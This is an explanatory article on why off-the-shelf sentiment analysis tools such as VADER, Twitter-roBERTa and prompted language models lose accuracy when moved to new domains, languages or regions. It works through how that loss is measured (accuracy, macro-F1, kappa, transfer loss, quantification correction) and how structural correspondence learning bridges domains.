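# Why off-the-shelf sentiment analysis tools lose accuracy in new domains, languages and regions

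## How sentiment analysers work and what changes between contexts

Sentiment analysis, or opinion mining, is the task of determining a text's polarity, meaning whether it expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. A program that does this is a sentiment analyser. Research took off around 2000 because reviews and other opinionated writing had become available online (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*, 2020). Companies now run analysers on customer feedback, and social scientists run them on tweets.

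Most of these users take an off-the-shelf tool, meaning one they use as supplied, without training or tuning it on their own texts. Its makers built it from one kind of text, the source, which is often American English reviews or tweets. The user applies it to another kind, the target. The two may differ in domain, a body of text with its own subject and style, such as film reviews or developers' messages. They may differ in register, the style that suits a situation, as an annual report differs from a chat between two employees about the same company. They may also differ in language variety, a form of a language tied to a place or group, such as Indian English or Moroccan Arabic, or in the language itself. Accuracy tends to fall when a tool is moved from source to target, and how far it falls depends on how the tool works and what has changed.

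### Four kinds of tool

The easiest kind of sentiment analyser to inspect combines a lexicon, a list of words with positive or negative scores, with a few rules. VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner) is a widely used example. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 candidates from older word lists, Western-style emoticons, initialisms such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh". Ten crowd workers rated each candidate from −4 to +4. Hutto and Gilbert kept just over 7,500 that had a non-zero average rating and on which the raters did not disagree too widely. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

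The rules came from 800 strongly positive or negative tweets, in which two experts noted what strengthened, weakened or reversed the feeling: exclamation marks, capital letters, degree words such as "very", the word "but", and negation. Hutto and Gilbert then wrote variants of 30 tweets and had people rate them to measure some of these effects. A degree word shifted the average rating by 0.293, so the program adds or subtracts that amount.

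*Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, is the version of VADER in a common Python library, and it lists the remaining constants needed to score a sentence by hand. For example, in "The food was not very good, but the staff were great," only "good" and "great" have entries in the lexicon.

| Step | "good" | "great" |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the score | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| "very" adds 0.293 to the word after it | 2.193 | 3.1 |
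| "not" within the three preceding words multiplies by −0.74 | −1.623 | 3.1 |
| "but" halves scores before it and raises those after it by half | −0.811 | 4.650 |

The two results add up to s = 3.839. The program then scales the sum to between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15), which here gives 0.704. Scores of 0.05 or higher count as positive, scores of −0.05 or lower as negative, and the rest as neutral, so the program classifies the sentence as positive. The same formula turns the 1.9 of "The book was good." into 0.4404, the score listed for that sentence on the *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

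A word without an entry in the lexicon contributes zero to the score. "How could anyone sit through this movie?", an example from early work on film reviews, contains no obviously negative word, so a lexicon has nothing to add up. A neutral result can therefore mean that the writer felt little or used words missing from the list, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases. The entries also reflect their origin. The code gives "the bomb" +3 and "cut the mustard" +2, and counts "hella" as a degree word. The lexicon's raters had all passed an English reading comprehension test.

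Another kind of tool drops the hand-made scores and derives them from labelled texts. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan trained classifiers on 700 positive and 700 negative film reviews. They represented each review d by the number of times nᵢ(d) that each feature fᵢ occurred in it, a feature being, for instance, one of the 16,165 words that appeared at least four times in the collection. One of their methods, Naive Bayes, picks the class c (positive or negative) with the highest value of

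P(c) × ∏ P(fᵢ | c)^nᵢ(d).

P(c) is the share of training reviews in the class, and P(fᵢ | c) is how frequent the word is in reviews of that class. A word's weight therefore depends on how much more often it appears in positive training reviews than in negative ones. Words that no one would put in a sentiment lexicon can become cues. When Pang and colleagues looked at word counts in the reviews, they found that "still" indicated a positive review ("Still, though, it was worth seeing") and the question mark a negative one ("What was the director thinking?"). These cues reflect how people write about films. In an email to a phone shop, "Is my order still on its way?" contains both cues but expresses neither praise nor blame.

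A pre-trained encoder needs far fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. An encoder is a neural network that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Its developers first train it on a very large body of unlabelled text, hiding some of the words and adjusting the network until it predicts them well. In *TweetEval*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, a general English encoder, and continued this hidden-word training on 60 million English tweets. They then added a layer that reduces the encoder's output to one number per label, and fine-tuned the whole network, which means they trained the existing model further on labelled examples, in this case some 45,000 tweets that people had marked positive, negative or neutral. The model needs no special rule for "not very good", because the encoder's numbers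 for "good" already vary with the words before it.

The resulting model and its successors are called Twitter-roBERTa. Language on Twitter changes quickly, and an encoder whose training text stops in 2019 has little basis for handling "COVID-19" or "lockdown". Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues therefore extended the training text in *TimeLMs* (2022) to about 124 million tweets, up to the end of 2021. Users can download and run the fine-tuned model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models. Its page there, *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), shows the output for "Covid cases are increasing fast!" as the label "Negative", with a score of 0.7236. *Opportunities and Challenges of Integrating ChatGPT in Education* (2025) is a typical application, in which the researchers ran Loureiro and colleagues' model on tweets about their subject. There the target resembled the source.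 However, such a tool has two sources, the unlabelled text and the labelled text, and a target can be close to one and far from the other.

The last type is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to an instruction. The user writes something like "Label this review positive, negative or neutral", pastes in the review and takes the answer as the label. This is called zero-shot use if the prompt includes no labelled examples. The model has no sentiment layer or fixed set of labels, so the user can ask for a "mixed" category or explain what should count as negative. Its training data is hard to describe precisely. The model is first trained on a huge mixture of web pages, books and other writing, in which some languages and regions are far better represented than others, and then trained further to respond to instructions. The label also depends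 heavily on the prompt, and one that asks only for "the sentiment" doesn't specify whose sentiment or towards what.

### Where the labels come from

Classifiers and fine-tuned encoders need thousands of labelled texts, and how developers obtain those texts ties the tool to a particular place and practice.

Star ratings are the easiest source of labels for training. Pang and colleagues used only reviews whose writers had given a star or number rating, converted the ratings to labels automatically, and deleted them from the text before training. Each label therefore reflects the writer's own judgement. But people give stars to films, hotels and products, not to messages to colleagues or annual reports, so a tool that depends on star ratings is initially built for reviews.

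On social media, hashtags and emoticons can also serve as labels. For *Experimenting with Distant Supervision for Emotion Classification*, Purver and Battersby (2012) gathered tweets with markers such as ":-(" or "#angry", removed the marker, and trained on the remaining words with the marker as the label. They classified six emotions; others had already used smileys in this way for positive and negative sentiment. Because the writer chose the marker, it helps label tweets whose mood an outsider could not guess, but its meaning depends on how the platform's users use it. Purver and Battersby suspected that some people wrote "#sad" to ridicule, and that some tweets collected as anger were about the game Angry Birds. The method yielded no neutral examples because it collected only tweets with markers.

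The remaining option is to pay people to label texts. Twitter-roBERTa's sentiment labels come from SemEval, a series of evaluations in which organisers release labelled texts and research teams compete on them. For the 2017 round, described in *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019), at least five crowd workers labelled each new tweet on a five-point scale, once for its overall polarity and once for its polarity towards a named topic. The two labels can differ. In one example given to the workers, a fan complains that a Saturday without Leeds United, an English football club, does not feel normal. The tweet is weakly negative overall but highly positive towards Leeds United.

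When three of five workers agreed on a label, the organisers kept it. Otherwise they averaged the answers and rounded at 0.4 instead of 0.5, which left somewhat fewer tweets in the neutral class. The border between "neutral" and "positive" in a tool trained on these tweets therefore depends partly on the rounding rule. It also matters which tweets were selected. The training pool included tweets from earlier rounds, and *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (2019) describes how the organisers of the 2013 and 2014 rounds used a lexicon to pick tweets that contained sentiment-bearing words. Tweets that convey a feeling without any such word were less likely to be included.

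### What can differ between source and target

In a collection of texts x with labels y, P(x) describes which texts occur and how often, P(y) is the share of each label, and P(y|x) is the probability that label y is right for text x. Training fits a tool to P(y|x) in the source, and the fit is best for texts that are common there.

The most visible change is in the distribution of words, P(x). Suppose a tool built on film reviews meets a review of walking boots: "The sole came away on the second hill." Readers of either kind of review would call the sentence negative, so its correct label has not changed, but the tool has little or no evidence about soles that come away. A lexicon returns zero, and a classifier relies on any weak cues in the other words.

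A change in P(y|x) is harder to notice, because every word may be familiar. "It put me to sleep in ten minutes" is a complaint about a film and a recommendation for a herbal tea. An analyser that receives only the sentence must give it the same label in both cases, so it will get one wrong. A large language model can avoid this error if the user adds to the prompt that the reviews concern tea. Cultural differences can have the same effect. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that people in some parts of the world may regard dating or alcohol much more negatively than people elsewhere.

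Sometimes words keep their meaning and only the mix of labels, P(y), changes. Suppose "The room was fine" is twice as common among satisfied hotel guests as among dissatisfied ones. In a source with equal numbers of both, the odds are two to one that its writer was satisfied, a probability of 2/3. In the hotel's complaints inbox, where only 20 per cent of messages are positive, the odds become 2 × 0.2/0.8, or one to two, and the probability drops to 1/3. The best guess changes from positive to negative, although guests use "fine" as before. The new mix changes P(y|x), the probability of a label given the text, but not P(x|y), the way satisfied and dissatisfied people write.

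Shifts of that size occur within a single benchmark. In the English data of Rosenthal and colleagues, about 16 per cent of the training tweets are negative, compared with 32 per cent of the 2017 test tweets, which cover different topics. They also point out that most political scientists and economists who analyse tweets want the overall distribution of sentiment, not the sentiment of single messages. A tool biased towards the class proportions of its training data can distort that distribution.

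The labellers may also have answered a different question. If asked what the writer of "The town's last bank closes on Friday" feels, a labeller could reasonably choose neutral, since the sentence only reports a fact. If asked whether the news is good, the same labeller would choose negative. Real instructions vary in this way. *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022) had labellers judge the news itself when a political tweet contained only a headline. Rosenthal and colleagues told theirs that labelling sentiment towards a topic required an opinion about that topic, not just a bad event connected with it. *EmoBank* (2022) had crowd workers rate the emotion the writer expressed in one task and the emotion an average reader would feel in another. The available labels also differ. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), native speakers labelling tweets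 in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, could choose "Mixed" or "Indeterminate" as well as the usual three labels. A tool with only three outputs cannot match those two extra labels. Some of a tool's apparent errors can therefore come from a mismatch between its task and the labellers' task.

Finally, the text may leave out something that its intended readers know. "Service was about as quick as the number 9 bus" is praise in a town where the number 9 runs every four minutes and an insult in a town where it rarely turns up. The label y depends on both the text x and a local fact k, so P(y|x, k) is close to 0 or 1 while P(y|x) is close to 0.5. The words are common and none of them has an unusual meaning. A labeller from elsewhere would also struggle with the sentence, so this is the only one of these differences that can make the test labels wrong as well as the tool's predictions.

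A new target usually involves several of these changes at once. Users can easily detect only unfamiliar words, by counting how many of the target's words are missing from the lexicon or the training texts. Detecting the other changes generally requires someone who knows the target to label a sample of it.

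## How a loss of accuracy is measured

To measure a loss of accuracy, people label a sample of texts from the new domain, language or region, score the tool by how well its labels match theirs, and compare that score with a baseline. There are several ways to compute the score and two common baselines, and these choices can reverse the result.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the tool's label matches the human label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), only 8.33 per cent of the Amazon music reviews in the training data were negative. A program that always answered "positive" would score about 92 per cent on such reviews.

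In a set of 1,000 reviews, 917 positive and 83 negative, a program that always answers "positive" is 91.7 per cent accurate. A working analyser that finds 60 of the negative reviews but also labels 80 positive reviews negative is only 89.7 per cent accurate. Yet only the analyser is of any use to someone looking for complaints.

Macro-F1 shows the difference because it scores each label separately. Precision is the share of the texts given a label that belong to it. Recall is the share of the texts belonging to a label that are given it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For "negative", the analyser has a precision of 60/140 = 0.43 and a recall of 60/83 = 0.72, which gives an F1 of 0.54. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so the 83 negative reviews count as much as the 917 positive ones.

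Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. The human labels 917 reviews positive and the analyser 860, so e = 0.917 × 0.860 + 0.083 × 0.140 = 0.800, and κ = (0.897 − 0.800) / (1 − 0.800) = 0.48.

| | Always "positive" | Analyser |
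|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 89.7% |
| F1 for "positive" | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| F1 for "negative" | 0 | 0.54 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.48 |

The class mix can also distort comparisons between collections. Glorot and colleagues moved a simple word-based classifier between four kinds of product, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and it got 24.3 per cent of the labels wrong on average. On the full collection of 22 kinds, which kept its natural mix, the average was 14.5 per cent. Always answering "positive" would produce 50 per cent errors on the balanced reviews but only about 19 per cent, averaged over the 22 kinds, on the full collection. The classifier therefore improved on this baseline by much less on the full collection, despite its lower error rate there.

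Kappa also depends on the number of labels. If the true labels are evenly spread, an accuracy of 70 per cent gives a kappa of 0.40 with two labels and 0.55 with three. Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, used a large language model to sort requests to chatbots by type, such as coding, advice or creative writing, and checked 200 of them by hand. The model and Klinger agreed on 87.5 per cent, slightly less than the analyser's 89.7 per cent above, yet kappa was 0.83, because chance agreement is low when there are several types and none dominates.

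### The visible drop and the transfer loss

Researchers who study how models travel often build a train-here, test-there table. Each row is the source a model was trained on, each column is the target it was tested on, and the diagonal holds every target's own model. Sheoran, Kanojia and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, did this for 20 domains of Amazon reviews, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews from each. These are their accuracies, in per cent, for two of the domains:

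| Trained on | Tested on books | Tested on electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 81.56 | 65.89 |
| Electronics | 67.83 | 85.16 |

The visible drop, read along a row, is the fall in a model's score from its source domain to the target. The transfer loss, read down a column, is the error on the target of a model trained elsewhere minus the error of a model trained on the target. The electronics model has the larger visible drop, 17.3 points against 15.7 for the books model. But the books model has the larger transfer loss, because it is 19.3 points behind the electronics model on electronics, while the electronics model is 13.7 points behind the books model on books. Book reviews were harder to classify, even for a model trained on them, so the books model started from a lower score and its drop looked smaller.

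Suppose a tool scores 90 per cent on its source and 75 per cent on the target, where a model trained on the target scores 82 per cent. The visible drop is 90 − 75 = 15 points. The transfer loss is 82 − 75 = 7 points, and the other 8 points reflect a harder target, since even the model trained on it scores below 90 per cent. The 75 per cent figure helps someone decide whether the labels are good enough to use, but someone deciding whether to train a new model needs the transfer loss, which is roughly the accuracy the new model would gain.

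Targets differ in difficulty far more than this example suggests. Klinger trained models on collections of texts labelled with emotions and tested each model on its own collection. The macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.97, on sentences constructed to express a particular emotion, to 0.17, on news labelled with the emotions of its readers. A model moved from the easiest of these collections to the hardest will show a large drop even if it transfers well. Published drops are therefore not always comparable, because Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, define the drop as the difference between a model's performance on the source and on the target, while Glorot and colleagues compare the model with one trained on the target.

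A ratio is often easier to average over many targets than a difference. The transfer ratio divides the brought-in model's score by that of the target's own model, here 75/82 = 0.91, and 1 means no loss. Klinger uses this ratio with macro-F1 and found that emotion models reached a median of 65 per cent of the own model's score when source and target were the same kind of text, and 53 per cent when they were not. Glorot and colleagues, who introduced a transfer ratio for sentiment, divided errors instead of scores. The same example then gives 25/18 = 1.39, and the number rises as the loss grows. The two versions can give different impressions. If the own model scores 97 per cent and the brought-in model 93, the ratio of scores is 0.96, which looks like a small loss, while the ratio of errors is 7/3 = 2.33.

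A ratio of accuracies can also be high when a tool does no better than chance. On a balanced two-label target, random guessing scores 50 per cent, which is 0.61 of the own model's 82. If the target in the example is balanced, the tool's kappa is 0.50 and the own model's is 0.64, so the ratio of kappas is 0.78, compared with 0.91 for the ratio of accuracies. It makes little sense to compare an accuracy ratio from one study with Klinger's macro-F1 ratios from another.

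The own model is also an imperfect yardstick, because its accuracy depends on its training data and method. A brought-in model sometimes beats it, which makes the transfer loss negative. This happened in 56 cells of Klinger's table, mostly on small collections. Glorot and colleagues found one such case for every target in their four-domain test, because they compared a network with richer features against a simpler own model. In *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink*, Mansour, Refaei and colleagues (2013) treated the own model as a ceiling, but a classifier trained on pooled data from 26 other domains beat it. On automotive reviews, where only 304 labelled texts were available, the own model scored 83.85 per cent and the pooled classifier 92.31.

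Users with enough labelled texts to train their own model hardly need an off-the-shelf tool. Most users have too few, so they can measure only the tool's score on the target texts and have to infer the transfer loss from published tables for similar texts.

### How many labelled texts a comparison needs

Another reason to doubt Mansour and colleagues' automotive figures is that the test set may have held only 26 reviews. The score of 92.31 per cent matches 24 correct answers out of 26, and two other classifiers in the same row scored 96.15 per cent, which matches 25 out of 26. With only 26 reviews, each one would move the score by almost four points.

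The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy a, measured on n randomly chosen texts, is √(a(1 − a)/n). About 95 per cent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. A score of 75 per cent on 300 labelled texts has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/300) = 0.025, so it is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many labels, or 1,200. A score of 92 per cent on 26 texts is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is more than the gap between the pooled classifier and the own model.

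A transfer loss is the difference between two scores, and both are uncertain. If the 75 and 82 per cent in the example came from separate samples of 300 texts, the 7-point loss would be uncertain by about 6.5 points either way, so the true loss could be close to zero. Testing both models on the same 300 texts gives a more precise estimate, because a batch that happens to be hard is hard for both. If the own model alone is right on 36 texts and the brought-in model alone on 15, the loss is still 7 points, but the uncertainty falls to about 4.6 points.

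Scores for rare labels are much less certain. A random sample of 300 music reviews like those of Glorot and colleagues would contain about 25 negative ones. A recall of 0.72 measured on 25 texts has a margin of error of about 18 points, and macro-F1 gives the negative label half the total weight. Labeling extra texts of the rare class reduces this uncertainty, but the sample then no longer has the target's class mix.

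### When only the total counts

Users who want only the overall share of positive texts usually get it by counting the tool's labels. A more accurate tool can give a worse estimate of this share. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2019) compares a classifier that makes 20 false positives and 20 false negatives with one that makes 18 and 20. The second is more accurate, but the first gets the share exactly right because its errors cancel out.

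Let p be the true share of positive texts, TPR (the true positive rate) the rate at which the tool calls positive texts positive, and FPR (the false positive rate) the rate at which it calls negative texts positive. The measured share m is then

m = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Suppose opinion is identical in two regions, with p = 0.5, and the tool's FPR is 0.10 in both. In one region, people write much as they do in the tool's training texts, and TPR is 0.80. In the other, the tool misses more of the local ways of praising something, and TPR is 0.65. The measured shares are 0.40 + 0.05 = 45 per cent and 0.325 + 0.05 = 37.5 per cent. A chart of these results would show the second region as clearly less satisfied, with no sign that the gap came from the tool.

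The same formula shows that such a tool understates trends. If the true share rises by 10 points, the measured share rises by 10 × (TPR − FPR), which is 7 points in the first region and 5.5 in the second. The errors cancel at only one value of p (one third in the first region), so the same tool can give the right total one year and a wrong one the next if p changes.

Solving for p gives a correction:

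p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second region, the formula gives (0.375 − 0.10) / (0.65 − 0.10) = 0.5, the true share. The standard procedure estimates TPR and FPR on the source, by setting aside part of the labelled training texts and counting the errors there. These rates carry over to the target only under label shift, in which P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, as in the hotel's complaints inbox. Moreo (2025) sets out this assumption in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) likewise restricts the formula to this kind of shift and warns that rates estimated on training data may be badly biased.

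The correction can make a comparison worse when regions have different ways of writing, because the tool's true positive rate (TPR) may not be the same in each. Suppose the user applies the first region's TPR of 0.80 to both. The estimate for the first region is 50 per cent, which is correct, but the estimate for the second is (0.375 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 39.3 per cent. The false gap grows from 7.5 points to 10.7, because dividing by 0.70 enlarges the existing error.

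Where the assumption does hold, the correction works well. In *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020), the error of corrected estimates stayed fairly stable as the class mix moved away from that of the training tweets. Esuli and colleagues trained on English Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and music, then estimated shares for German, French and Japanese reviews of the same products. They drew 2,100 samples of 200 reviews, with between 1 and 99 per cent positive. A version of the correction that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels had the lowest absolute error of the methods they tried, even though its error rates came from English alone. So the rates can sometimes carry over to another language, at least between customers of one shop reviewing the same kinds of product. For regional comparisons, it is safer to label a sample in each region and estimate both rates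 there. The user can then reuse these rates each month, as long as the way people write does not change.

### Estimating the loss without labels

Labelling costs time and money, so researchers have looked for signs of trouble that a program can compute from unlabelled texts. One of the oldest is the proxy A-distance, which measures how different two domains are. Someone mixes texts from both, trains a classifier to tell which domain each text came from, and records its error ε on new texts. The distance is

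2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), 1.6 if its error is 10 per cent, and 2 if it never errs. Elsahar and Gallé leave out the factor 2, so their scale ends at 1. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira used the measure in 2007 to compare kinds of product review. It is based on the idea that a sentiment model should transfer well between domains that are hard to tell apart.

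A larger A-distance usually goes with a larger loss of accuracy, but not always. Glorot and colleagues trained a neural network on unlabelled reviews from all their domains and used its output as features for the sentiment classifier. The average error on a new domain fell from 24.3 to 16.7 per cent, yet the A-distance rose. They attribute this to the network separating the features that mark the product from those that mark the sentiment. The domains became easier to tell apart, but their differences no longer harmed accuracy. The A-distance also measures only a change in P(x), so it would be zero for two collections that contained the same sentences with opposite correct labels.

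Elsahar and Gallé used measures of the distance between domains to predict how many points of accuracy a model would lose in a new domain. Their 23 domains were 21 kinds of Amazon product, Yelp reviews and film reviews. For a model trained on one domain, they measured the distance to several other labelled domains and recorded the drop in accuracy on each. They fitted a straight line to these results and used it to predict the drop in a new domain from its distance alone. The best measure was an A-distance computed on the sentiment model's own internal representation of the texts. Its predictions missed the true drop by 2.15 points on average, compared with 5.2 for always guessing the average drop. The method needs labelled sets from other domains, though three were enough for an acceptable error.

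The researchers then tagged every text with the name of its domain, which has no bearing on sentiment but makes the domains very easy to tell apart. The ordinary A-distance reached its maximum for every pair of domains, and forecasts based on it became no better than guessing the average. Forecasts based on the model's confidence were more accurate, with an average error of about 2.8 points. Real texts contain many similar markers that have no bearing on sentiment, such as a shop's name or a standard greeting.

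Confidence here means the probability that a classifier attaches to its chosen label. Moreo describes a common method that uses it, average thresholded confidence. If the tool is right on 90 per cent of labelled source texts, the user finds the probability that 90 per cent of those texts exceed, say 0.65. If only 78 per cent of the target's texts exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy there is 78 per cent. This works as long as a given probability means the same thing in the source and the target. A classifier trained on film reviews would give "It put me to sleep in ten minutes" a high probability of being negative, and would give it the same probability in a review of a herbal tea, where it is praise. Another method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the labelled source texts that resemble the target's. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), like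 most methods of this kind, it assumes that P(y|x) has not changed, and researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

Moreo's main result explains why these methods need some such assumption. For two labels, Moreo proves that a perfect solution to any one of three problems also solves the other two: estimating the true share of positives, estimating the tool's accuracy, and turning its confidence into correct probabilities. In the second region above, for example, the tool calls 37.5 per cent of texts positive and is right on 86.7 per cent of those. It calls the other 62.5 per cent negative and is right on 72 per cent of them. Knowing those two accuracies is enough to compute the true share as 0.375 × 0.867 + 0.625 × 0.28 = 0.5. A user who cannot know the true share therefore cannot know both accuracies, whatever formula they use.

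Recent methods use outside knowledge to get around this. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, point out that a model's confidence, and the agreement between similar models, can stay high when predictions are consistently wrong. They therefore compare the model under test with a large general-purpose one. On image classification, their estimates of the error rate were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. If a model's true accuracy is 75 per cent, an estimate from 300 randomly chosen labelled texts is off by about 2 points on average, and about 28 texts would be enough to match the 6.5. These methods may do better on text than on images, as Elsahar and Gallé's smaller errors suggest, but an hour of labelling would probably still give an estimate at least as good.

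A user may only want to know in which domains a tool does worst, to label texts there first. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) had a second model predict which texts a classifier would get wrong. They ranked the domains by the number of predicted errors and compared this ranking with the true one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On offensive-language tweets from 15 American cities, the best second model had an average correlation of 0.64. On sentiment in 15 categories of Amazon reviews, the best had a correlation of 0.39, and the model that had done best on the tweets scored about zero.

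Rammouz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the size of the true gaps in accuracy. Accuracy on the Amazon categories clustered around 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so small estimation errors were enough to change the ranking. When the researchers artificially widened the gaps, the correlations rose. Large losses are therefore easier to detect without labels than small ones, but the best method on one dataset did much worse on the other, so a user cannot tell in advance which method to trust.

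Paraphrases can reveal errors without human labels. If a tool labels two sentences with the same meaning differently, at least one label is wrong. *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools* (Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues, 2021) found such contradictions in all kinds of tool. In one example, SenticNet, a tool based on a network of concepts, rated "Trump softens stance on China technology crackdown" positive and a paraphrase of it negative. However, consistent labels can still be wrong. VADER labelled all eight texts in that example neutral, while the human labels were all positive or negative.

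Treating a large language model's labels for the sample as the truth can hide errors in one category, even when overall agreement with human labels is high. In Klinger's check of chatbot requests, the model agreed closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.83, but found only 22 per cent of the requests for advice.

### Agreement between labellers as a limit

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree, and no tool can match both labels when two people label a text differently. Klinger reports a kappa of only 0.43 between annotators asked whether a text describes an event, which seems easier to judge than what its writer feels.

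A small model shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are two labels and each labeller is right on a share r of the texts, with mistakes that are independent of other people's. Two labellers then agree on r² + (1 − r)² of the texts, which is 82 per cent if r is 0.9. A tool that is right on a share t scores

t × r + (1 − t) × (1 − r)

against one labeller. Even a flawless tool scores only 90 per cent here, and a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74. If three people label every text and the majority decides, the labels are right on 97 per cent of texts and the same tool scores 78. Some of the 8 points put down to a "harder target" earlier may therefore be mistakes in the target's labels.

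Labelling errors can make a tool appear to lose accuracy between regions when it has not. Suppose a tool is right on 80 per cent of texts in both regions, but the labellers are right on 95 per cent in one and 85 per cent in the other, perhaps because they know the second variety less well. The measured accuracies are then 77 and 71 per cent. Having two people label part of each sample guards against this, because the kappa between them can be compared with the kappa between tool and labeller. If the kappa between tool and labeller is 0.60, the tool has little measurable room to improve when the kappa between the two people is 0.62, and a lot when it is 0.85.

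High agreement between labellers is reassuring only if their mistakes are independent, and people who lack the same local knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. If three outsiders all mistake the remark about the number 9 bus for an insult, they will agree perfectly, and a tool that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

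## Classifiers moved between kinds of text

Pang and colleagues trained and tested their 2002 classifiers on film reviews. In *Customizing Sentiment Classifiers to New Domains*, Aue and Gamon (2005) worked with texts from four domains and found that classifiers moved unchanged from one to another did poorly. Since most domains had few labelled texts, they also compared four ways to customise a classifier without a large labelled set from the new domain. Much later research has likewise measured the loss in accuracy and then tried to reduce it without labelling many new texts.

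### Four kinds of Amazon review

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, built a collection of Amazon reviews that many later studies have reused. It covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each category has 1,000 positive reviews (more than three stars), 1,000 negative reviews (fewer than three) and several thousand unlabelled ones.

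Four categories give twelve pairs of source and target. Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, tested all twelve with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up one weight for each word or word pair in a review. They did not train models on the target categories' own reviews, but Mansour and colleagues did, using the same reviews and type of classifier. The two studies split the data differently, so the transfer losses in brackets, in percentage points, are approximate.

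| Target | Own model | Trained on books | Trained on DVDs | Trained on electronics | Trained on kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 81.5 | – | 73.6 (7.9) | 67.9 (13.6) | 67.7 (13.8) |
| DVDs | 83.0 | 76.0 (7.0) | – | 69.2 (13.8) | 70.2 (12.8) |
| Electronics | 84.5 | 70.0 (14.5) | 70.9 (13.6) | – | 81.6 (2.9) |
| Kitchen | 83.5 | 74.0 (9.5) | 73.2 (10.3) | 82.4 (1.1) | – |

Sentiment classifiers lose about 10 percentage points of accuracy on average when moved to another kind of text. A classifier trained on book reviews gets 30 per cent of electronics reviews wrong, almost twice the error rate of one trained on electronics reviews. Classifiers moved between electronics and kitchen appliance reviews lose little accuracy in either direction.

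Vocabulary explains most of this pattern. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde, 2018) gives "well-written" as a word that matters for books and "reliable" as one that matters for electronics. A classifier trained on book reviews therefore gives "reliable" almost no weight. Buyers of headphones and toasters, by contrast, both complain that the product stopped working after a week.

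### Shared words as bridges

Structural correspondence learning is a method for connecting "well-written" to "reliable" without labelled electronics reviews. Blitzer had developed it with other colleagues for tagging parts of speech, and the 2007 study adapted it to sentiment. It relies on pivots, words that are common in both domains and express the same sentiment in each, such as "excellent" and "terrible".

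The program first collects words and word pairs that are frequent in the unlabelled reviews of both categories, then keeps the ones that best predict the label in the source category. These are called pivots. Ziser and Reichart required at least ten occurrences in each category and kept 1,000 pivots.

For every pivot, the program then trains a small classifier to predict, from the other words in a review, whether that pivot occurs in it. This step needs no human labels, because anyone can check whether a review contains "excellent". Each small classifier produces one weight per ordinary word. Side by side, the weights form a matrix with a row for every ordinary word and a column for every pivot. Here is an invented corner of it:

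| | "excellent" | "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| "well-written" | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| "reliable" | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| "cumbersome" | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The rows for "well-written" and "reliable" are similar because both words tend to occur with "excellent" and not with "terrible", even if they never occur in the same review. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that capture most of the variation among the rows. In this example the main direction is (0.77, −0.64). Multiplying each row by this direction gives 1.00 for "well-written", 0.86 for "reliable" and −0.77 for "cumbersome".

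The program adds up these values over the words of a review and appends the total to the review's ordinary word features. When the final sentiment classifier trains on labelled book reviews, it gives the new feature a positive weight, because reviews containing "well-written" score high on it and are usually positive. An electronics review containing "reliable" also scores high, so the classifier is more likely to label it positive, even though it has no labelled examples of that word. In practice the program uses 50 to 150 directions instead of one.

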